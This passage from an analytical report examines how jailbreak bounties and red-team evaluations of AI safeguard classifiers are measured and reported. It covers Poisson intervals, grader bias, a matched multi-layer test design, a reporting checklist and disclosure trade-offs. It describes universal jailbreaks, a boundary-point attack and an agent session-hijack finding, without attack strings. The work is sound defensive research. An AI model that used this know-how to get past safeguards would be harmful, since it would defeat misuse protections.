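| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Invited experts and accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Not announced | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

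A prize for the first success is a poor way to measure how often attacks succeed, because everyone else has less reason to continue once someone has won it. The developer learns how long the first jailbreak took but not how many others were possible. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement gives the rules but not the number of participants, queries or jailbreaks found, so outsiders cannot tell from it how well the safeguards held.

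### Four campaigns with published counts

The most useful published figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, who report four red-teaming campaigns against successive Anthropic systems. The first system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its campaign probably included the May 2025 programme. Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of the eight questions.

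| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Finds per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

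The rates are in the paper, but the intervals are not. They come from treating finds as Poisson events, which means that finds occur independently and at a constant average rate. If $\mu$ is the number of finds that a campaign would produce on average, the probability of exactly $k$ finds is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

For the newest system, which had one find, the upper limit is the $\mu$ at which a campaign would produce one find or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the $\mu$ at which it would produce at least one find only 2.5% of the time:

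$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 5.57 \qquad\qquad 1 - e^{-\mu} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 0.025$$

Dividing both by 198 gives the limits per thousand queries. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one, because one event contains very little information about a rate.

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems overlap, but overlap alone is a crude test. A direct comparison starts from the 14 finds in the two campaigns together. The newest system received 22.2% of the queries, so if the two systems were equally hard to break, each find would have a 22.2% chance of belonging to it. The chance that at most one of the 14 would do so is

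$$0.778^{14} + 14 \times 0.222 \times 0.778^{13} \approx 0.15$$

If the systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newest one would therefore occur about 15% of the time, which most researchers would not treat as reliable evidence of a difference. If the newest campaign had run three times as long at the same rate, with three finds in 594,000 queries, the figure would have been about 2%.

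There is somewhat better evidence that exchange classifiers improved on the separate classifiers. The three later systems, which all use exchange classifiers, together had eight finds in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. The same calculation gives 0.045, but this grouping was chosen after the results were known, which makes a low figure easier to get.

### Why a query is not an independent trial

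The calculation treats each query as an independent chance of success, but a red-teamer may send thousands of small variations on one idea, learn from the refusals and submit a single report. In the newest campaign, participants sent about 114 queries per estimated hour, or about one every 30 seconds, so many queries were probably minor edits or came from scripts.

Vulnerabilities can also be related to one another. Suppose the 13 found in the oldest system were versions of only five ideas, while the one found in the newest system was a single idea. Comparing ideas instead of vulnerabilities would raise the figure from 0.15 to about 0.60. The paper doesn't report how many people found the vulnerabilities or how similar the attacks were, so readers can't make this correction.

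A bounty programme's query count includes many queries that would have failed even without a safeguard. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the prototype bounty on a model without safeguards, only about 16% produced an answer that counted as harmful. The team thinks participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer addressed the original ones.

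Cunningham and colleagues also restrict the denominator to queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, because some people might use free access to Claude for ordinary work. This is sensible, since these systems refuse less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic, but it makes the denominator partly depend on the classifiers being tested. If a participant sends 1,000 queries, all of them count when a strict system refuses 60, but none count when a more permissive system refuses 40. The filter could also exclude the attackers a developer should worry about, those careful enough to rarely trigger a refusal.

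Minimum discovery times are also hard to compare across systems, because the minimum tends to fall as the number of finds rises. The newest system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum of the four systems. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours for every system, the quickest of 13 finds would take 2.3 hours on average. The team warns that measures other than the rate per query depend more on how much red-teaming took place.

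The point estimates fall or hold steady from each system to the next, and the best single guess is still that the newest system is the hardest to break. The upper limit of its interval, 0.028 per thousand, is about one find in 35,000 queries by these participants under these rules. A developer therefore has reasonable grounds to choose the newest system on cost without expecting it to be much weaker. The oldest system's rate is nearly four times the newest's, but the data do not support a claim that the newest is nearly four times as robust.

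### Changes between campaigns

Before the third campaign, Anthropic replaced four of the programme's eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their rubrics to show what a good answer had to contain. It also clarified what it meant by a universal jailbreak and stopped counting queries against a limited allowance of credits.

The top reward rose to $35,000. Payments increased for attacks that answered more questions and decreased for narrower ones. Each answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail also multiplied the reward by 1.05. This is a modest incentive to improve a single answer that already passes, but if the multipliers compound, eight answers with that much detail would raise the reward by about 48%.

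Better information and larger prizes should have increased the number of finds per query, so a low rate in the later campaigns is more impressive than it would be under the old rules. But free queries encourage people to send more, which lowers the rate even if they find just as much. Lower pay for narrower attacks may also have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six questions, although such attacks count as high-risk vulnerabilities. The published figures don't show which effects were larger.

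The guarded model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that their first two systems can still be compared, because earlier work found that the classifiers mattered more than the model. This argument is weaker for the newest system, because its probe reads the guarded model's own activations. Testing old and new systems at the same time, with participants randomly assigned to them, would remove most of these difficulties.

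### Who takes part

The number of attacks that got answers to all eight questions fell from four in the first campaign to one in the second and none in the third and fourth. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, the cascade, according to a footnote in the paper.

The footnote shows that a bounty with no finds reveals little about people who didn't take part. With no finds, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 3, as it was for the 1,000 random candidates in Timm and colleagues' study. For the third system, that corresponds to at most one universal jailbreak per 190,000 queries on average. This limit applies to the bounty's participants, but a few experts with better tools succeeded. More queries from the same participants would not necessarily have revealed what those experts could do.

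The same calculation applies to the 1,000-hour bounty that SecurityWeek reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5. If testers found one universal jailbreak per 330 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

A bounty has advantages over a small team of employees because it attracts people with different skills and habits, pays mainly for results and makes participants attack the whole system. The prototype bounty exposed the error that let through 128 extra tokens, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. But average pay of $20 an hour is unlikely to attract many leading specialists, and most participants earn little or nothing. An attack also earns a reward if it extracts half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants have little reason to develop it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

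Short programmes miss attacks that take longer to develop. If the public demonstration had lasted five days instead of seven, Anthropic would have reported that nobody passed all eight levels. Ongoing programmes such as OpenAI's reduce this problem, though participants' effort may fall after the first few weeks. The developer also has to publish the dates when each version of the safeguard was under attack.

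### Findings that nobody reports

Participants may also withhold the jailbreaks they find. OpenAI doubled its reward for GPT-5.5 while the programme was running, so someone who found a universal jailbreak in May and waited until July to report it could have earned twice as much, provided nobody else claimed the reward first. A participant might also save an attack for the next model or sell it elsewhere. The developer cannot tell from its figures whether a participant withheld a jailbreak or failed to find one.

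Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that non-disclosure agreements make this worse. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, and it isn't clear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The developer, which has a reputation to protect, grades submissions against a rubric that participants may not be able to see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that some capable people avoid the bounties or publish jailbreaks on social media instead.

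Both writers have an interest in the matter, because Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. They accept that a developer needs time to fix a jailbreak before it becomes public. They propose that agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also want published rubrics and an independent expert to hear appeals.

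People outside a bounty programme often have nowhere to report vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's reason is that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

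The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have published joint guidance on such programmes. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far methods for disclosing software flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that the guidance sets out principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The guidance draws on the NCSC's toolkit for ordinary software vulnerabilities and on UK AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two bodies think bounties like those of OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful for reducing the risk from bypasses.

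A disclosure channel such as Anthropic's cyber programme can collect findings from people who would never join a private bounty. However, the number of reports is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength, because the developer doesn't know how many people tried and failed. Ten reports in a month could mean that the safeguard is weak or that many people were looking for jailbreaks.

### Government and contracted testers

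Governments and specialist firms can do work that is difficult in a bounty. UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI all tested versions of the systems in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. A developer would hesitate to give hundreds of bounty participants the access that UK AISI and CAISI have had.

Deeper access lets a tester investigate why an attack works, and a longer relationship lets the tester try again after the developer has made a repair. Contracted testers can also look for flaws that nobody would have a reason to seek under a bounty that paid only for answers to ten biology questions. Burges Salmon, a law firm, summarises one such case, in which CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could combine ordinary software flaws with an attack on the agent to control a user's session remotely. The demonstration succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI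 deployed fixes within one business day.

These testers are few, may share the same methods and assumptions, and depend on the developer for access. Gleave's organisation has contacts at many AI companies, but he and Barton-Cooper write that developers dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to fix them.

Developers can run a bounty alongside a contracted team, giving bounty participants ordinary access and the contracted team full information about the same version. If only the contracted team finds a universal jailbreak, the flaw exists but this group of outsiders did not report it within the time and money available. The developer should then repair the flaw and have both groups attack the new version.

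## Reporting results so that they can be compared

Cunningham and colleagues published two figures that measure different things. On about 7,000 stored exchanges, their best probe had an attack success rate of 1.4%. In human red-teaming of their production system, participants found 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or about 0.0005%. The first figure is about 2,800 times the second, but this doesn't mean the stored attacks worked 2,800 times as often as the live ones, because the first is a rate of successful attacks and the second is a rate of vulnerabilities found per query.

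The 1.4% and the 0.005 can't be compared directly because they are measures of different things. The 1.4% is the number of individual harmful answers that the probe missed, as a share of stored exchanges. The 0.005 is the number of strategies that each worked on most of the target questions, divided by the total number of queries the red-teamers sent. The first figure is also for a probe alone on Claude Sonnet 4, while the second is for a probe and a text classifier together on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

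Mismatches of this kind are common even when both figures are called "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing such rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for GCG on the same model. For their own method, the researchers drew 392 responses to each request and graded the most promising one. For GCG, they graded a single response. Even if each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries produce at least one harmful response about 98% of the time.

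Chouldechova and colleagues sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition alone evidently accounts for much of a sophisticated method's apparent success.

### Calibration, dates and graders

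McKenzie and colleagues set their pipelines to refuse 15% of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues mostly used a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. This choice can greatly change how many attacks the same detector misses. Suppose its scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 on harmless traffic and 3 on attacks. It misses 54% of attacks at a threshold of 3.09, which refuses 0.1% of harmless traffic, and 2.5% at a threshold of 1.04, which refuses 15%.

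*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends publishing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for defences that reject suspicious inputs. The curve shows the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so readers can compare two detectors tested on the same traffic at any refusal rate they choose.

Two tests of the same model, even days apart, may involve different safeguards, because a developer can replace a detector without changing the model's name. The boundary-point attack of Davies and colleagues and Anthropic's tests of its probe system both involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the attack dates from November 27, 2025, four days before the probe system's shadow deployment began. Neither paper shows that the two teams tested the same safeguard.

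The grader is a less obvious source of error. If attacks truly succeed on a share $\alpha$ of requests, and the grader recognises a share $t$ of the successes and wrongly passes a share $w$ of the failures, the expected result is

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,\alpha + w\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the reported success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, $t$ and $w$ are 76% and 16% on one system and 90% and 30% on the other. Equal overall grader accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

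Timm and colleagues' automated grader missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. If attacks truly worked half the time in both areas, and the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as jailbreaks in each, the measured success rate would be about 35% in biology and 45% in cyber. The model would appear safer in biology only because the grader missed more jailbreaks there. The team checked its grader on responses from models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but not on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two new models for which the team reported no universal jailbreak.

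### A matched design

These problems largely disappear if testers vary only the attack and the set of detectors, and keep the same frozen system, questions, grader and refusal rate. In the design below, they test the probe alone, the text classifier alone, and both together. The developer recalibrates each configuration to refuse the same share of the same ordinary traffic.

A red-team evaluation must use questions whose answers would do real harm. Otherwise, a high attack success rate is not evidence of a weak safeguard. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered.

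Testers then run four kinds of test on each configuration:

1. In static replay, they run a fixed collection of older attacks.
2. In the transfer test, they develop an attack on a substitute system that they built themselves, then try it on the real one.
3. In the single-layer tests, they develop one attack against the probe with the classifier switched off, and another against the classifier with the probe switched off.
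4. In the joint test, they develop an attack against both detectors together.

They try every finished attack on all three configurations and on the model with no detectors. The table gives invented results for 200 questions. Each figure is the share of questions for which the attack got a useful answer without being blocked.

| Attack | No detectors | Probe only | Classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
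| Static replay | 70% | 6% | 5% | 1% |
| Transfer | 66% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Aimed at the probe | 62% | 48% | 9% | 6% |
| Aimed at the classifier | 64% | 11% | 40% | 7% |
| Aimed at both | 54% | 35% | 30% | 22% |

Differences down a column measure adaptation. Against both detectors, success rises from 1% in static replay to 22% for the joint attack. Some of that rise may come from extra attempts, so testers should rerun the static attacks, with random rewording, up to the joint attack's query budget. If their success rate then reaches 5%, repetition accounts for 4 of the 21 points and adaptation for the other 17. The transfer result of 4% is what an attacker could achieve without practising on the real system.

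The value of a second layer is harder to read from the table. Suppose the developer already has the classifier and is thinking of adding the probe. Three comparisons suggest themselves:

| Comparison | Classifier only | Both | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| The attack aimed at the classifier | 40% | 7% | 33 points |
| The best attack on each configuration | 40% | 22% | 18 points |

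The 33-point reduction applies only to an attacker who has beaten the classifier and doesn't adapt when the probe is added. The developer should use the 18-point reduction, which applies to an attacker who adapts to whatever safeguards are in place. The static comparison gives a smaller reduction in points but a larger one in proportion, because the probe stops four-fifths of the static attacks that beat the classifier but lowers the best adaptive attack's success rate by less than half. Against an adaptive attacker, adding the classifier to the probe lowers the success rate by 26 points, from 48% to 22%.

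Several checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend for image classifiers also apply to this table. The highest figure in each column should come from the attack aimed at that configuration, as it does here. If the transfer attack had beaten the joint attack on the full system, the joint search would have been too weak or too short. Testers should make the same comparison question by question, because an average can hide questions on which only the supposedly weaker attack succeeded. They should also confirm that doubling the search budget raises the figures only slightly.

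The column without detectors shows which attacks would have failed anyway, and how much disguising an attack reduces its success rate. With the detectors off, the joint attack gets useful answers to 54% of questions, compared with 70% for the static attacks.

With 200 questions, the 95% interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 9 to 27 points, if the two results are treated as independent. This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different red team might have found a much better attack on one of the configurations, so several teams should carry out each search separately. A team that has spent a month on the classifier also has a head start on the joint system, so the organisers should assign teams to searches at random or vary the order in which each team does them.

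The design takes a lot of work but is feasible. It requires four searches: one on the substitute, one on each layer and one on the joint system. With three teams per search and 100 hours per team, the searches take 1,200 hours in total, less than the 1,736 hours that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for red-teaming their production system.

McKenzie and colleagues' tests on ClearHarm come fairly close to a published example of comparable reporting. They used the same pipeline, requests, grader and refusal rate for non-adaptive, transfer and staged attacks. They also removed the strings that attackers used to beat the classifiers from each answer before grading it, so that the strings couldn't fool the grader as well. But the attacks had very different compute budgets, and the pipeline had no probe.

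### Existing guidance

No official standard yet covers this kind of test in full. The closest is a five-step process in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the planned safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The order is important because a result such as a 2% success rate can only be judged a pass or a failure against a requirement set beforehand, such as "a novice with a week and $1,000 must not get detailed answers".

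Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, a claim of security is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, describe existing evaluations as a patchwork of evidence that is hard to connect to decisions. They propose that red-teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards and that the developer use this estimate to model how much the AI assistant adds to the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) notes that some developers and researchers have begun to estimate the remaining risk based on both the individual controls and how effective they are in combination.

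Most of the 2026 guidance is about automated benchmarks. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, but some of its advice is still useful here, especially on keeping records.

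### A reporting checklist

The checklist below draws on Carlini and colleagues' list for image classifiers and on the AI Security Institute's principles, and adds items for systems that combine a probe and a text classifier.

| Item | What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The model, each detector's version, the test dates and any change during the test | Developers replace detectors without renaming the model |
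| Decision rule | How the scores combine and what action follows | The same scores can pass under one rule and fail under another |
| Access tier | What attackers knew, saw and could change, and whether bans applied | Failure with little access is weak evidence about attackers with more |
| Budgets | Queries, flags, accounts, compute, hours, money and research time for each attack | An attack can be cheap in one currency and very expensive in another |
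| Attack development | Each approach in the order testers tried it, with the reason for each change | Readers can judge whether the testers gave up too early |
| Success definition | What counts as one success, the denominator, attempts per question, and the grader's error rates | Two rates with the same name may measure different things |
| Per-layer results | Which layer raised an alarm, by what margin, and results with each layer off | A combined rate doesn't show which layer to repair |
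| Failures | Unsuccessful attacks, abandoned runs, outages and grading errors | Testers who publish only selected runs can get almost any result |
| Uncertainty | Raw counts, intervals and the number of independent teams | One discovery more or less can change a rate completely |
| Costs to ordinary users | Refusal rates on general and specialist traffic, added delay and compute | A detector that refuses everything stops every attack |
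| Withheld material | What the report leaves out, why, and who outside the company has seen it | Readers can tell a deliberate omission from missing evidence |

A record of how an attack was developed shows whether its success rate was still rising when the allotted hours ran out, which readers could not tell from a final figure of, say, 8%. Tramèr and colleagues described each of their 13 attacks in the order in which they had worked, starting with their first guesses about how the defence might fail. They also did not choose which defences to present according to the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly asks evaluators who refine a test to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

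Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because the person applying them made a correctable error. A tester who reports "12 methods failed" should therefore show that each method works on an unguarded model, or on a defence that other researchers have already broken.

Reporting uncertainty also requires more than an interval around each rate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* points out that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance, or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The rate for all the questions an attacker might ask is a different quantity from the rate for these 200 questions, and it is much less certain.

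Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and urge readers not to follow it blindly. An ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all. The same caution applies to the list above. Following it makes a result easier to interpret but cannot make up for a weak attack.

### A 2026 paper against the checklist

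Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's production system in a research paper rather than a system card, but their description is among the most detailed public accounts of a deployed probe and text classifier, so it is a fair test.

Its most complete item is the definition of success, which lacks only the grader's error rate. It also states the decision rule clearly, except for the thresholds.

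The paper is less complete on the system version, access and budgets. It names the guarded model and the model from which Anthropic built the classifier, and it dates the shadow deployment but not the red-teaming. Participants had API access to the guarded model, but the paper doesn't state whether they could tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, or whether their accounts were exempt from bans. It gives the total queries, the estimated hours and the top reward, but not the number of participants or flagged queries.

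The paper reports results for each layer only on stored exchanges. In that test, the team used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, while the production probe runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper cannot show how much the second layer adds against an attacker who adapts, because it includes no live attacks on each layer alone.

The team deserves credit for disclosing that outside experts succeeded against the earlier cascade, but it doesn't report what UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI found. Participants had to document how they developed their attacks, but the paper doesn't even outline that history. It gives no confidence intervals for the vulnerability rates, though readers can calculate them from the counts it provides.

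The team reports most of the effects on ordinary users but is inconsistent about the period its refusal rates cover. According to the appendix, the rates come from the first week after each system's deployment. In the main text, the newest system's 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment. Rates can change between a first week and a full month, which is a reason for caution about small differences between systems. The team also doesn't report how many extra false alarms the probe raises on harmless science questions, which a biologist choosing a model would want to know.

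Finally, the team doesn't say in the paper what it withheld for safety. It probably withheld the thresholds and the target questions for that reason, but a reader can't tell whether the attack history is missing because it is dangerous or because nobody thought it worth including.

### Publishing without helping attackers

Researchers who study image classifiers usually release everything. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing source code and trained models because even careful evaluations can contain subtle errors that only outsiders will find. Without such a release, outsiders have to rebuild a defence before they can check it. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the group of 2018 defences tested in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times as long as attacking them.

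A developer that guards a model against weapons misuse can't safely release its detector or a full attack history. Attackers could practise on the detector, and the attack history is close to a set of instructions for getting past it.

Davies and colleagues' paper on the boundary-point attack is a good example of a compromise. They told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it. The paper explains the central idea and gives the query counts, costs and test dates, but it omits the code and the strings that worked against the commercial systems. A footnote lists the kinds of material omitted: improvements to the method's efficiency and stability, human-written jailbreaks, and other ways to get fuller answers.

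The team published partly because defenders need to know about the attack and there is no single patch to wait for. They add that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar ideas already. That is a guess, and it doesn't apply to less skilled attackers, who may learn of the idea from the paper. The team left out details to hinder this group, and experienced engineers had trouble rebuilding the attack, which suggests that the omissions help.

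Much of the checklist can be published with little risk, because test dates, denominators, refusal rates, budgets and the number of teams don't help anyone write an attack. Attack histories, target questions with their rubrics, and the margin by which each attack missed a threshold are much more sensitive. Results broken down by layer or subject are moderately sensitive, since they show an attacker where to start. Timm and colleagues published the estimated cost of a jailbreak for each model in each area of misuse, but sent the unredacted transcripts only to the companies concerned. Publishing the costs is easier to defend because they adapted most of their techniques from public sources, so attackers could have found the weak models by trying those techniques themselves.

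The AI Security Institute recommends that developers let third parties review their full justification and publish a version of it, redacted if necessary. The developer could publish that version after fixing the faults. Before the test starts, the developer can also publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of the questions, rubrics and test plan. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but reviewers who later receive the files can use it to confirm that nobody changed them after seeing the results.

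Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, and this risk underlies Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about hidden grading rubrics. The AI Security Institute reasonably accepts that a developer need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone, but a report should separate commercial reasons for an omission from safety reasons. An outside reviewer who has seen the material can then confirm that the safety reasons are genuine.

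### Standardising adaptive results

One objection is that adaptive results can't be standardised. An adaptive attack changes with its target, so any procedure that prescribes the same attack for every system is a static test. Timm and colleagues, for example, got comparable figures for several companies' models by using only static attacks.

The objection applies to the attacks but not to the measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between how evaluators obtain a model's outputs and how they grade them. It says grading should always be comparable, but prompting may vary when the aim is to find the most a model can do. The network was writing about capability tests, but the distinction also fits red-teaming well. Two teams can use entirely different attacks and still use the same questions, grader, refusal rate, effort limits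 and rule for counting a success.

That leaves differences in skill. If one company's red team needs 40 hours to break its system and another's needs 80, the second system may be stronger or the second team may be slower. The best remedy is to have the same teams attack both systems, which competing companies may not allow. A cheaper one extends Carlini and colleagues' advice to try new attacks on defences that are already known to be weak. Each team first attacks a common reference safeguard:

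| Team | Hours to break the reference | Hours to break its own company's system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 4 |

On these invented figures, the system that lasted 40 hours looks harder to break than the one that lasted 80. The ratio is a better comparison than the raw hours, but it is still crude. A team may happen to be good at breaking the reference and bad at breaking the target, and everyone will eventually learn how to break a reference that stays the same.

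*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) presents a draft four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own aims. NIST therefore seems to accept that evaluations will differ between organisations. Complete reporting is more important when tests are customised, because readers can't assume that any two were alike.

Some results don't need to be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teamers often want only to prove that a failure exists. A developer who receives a working jailbreak for a dangerous request can start repairing the safeguard without knowing how it compares with another company's.
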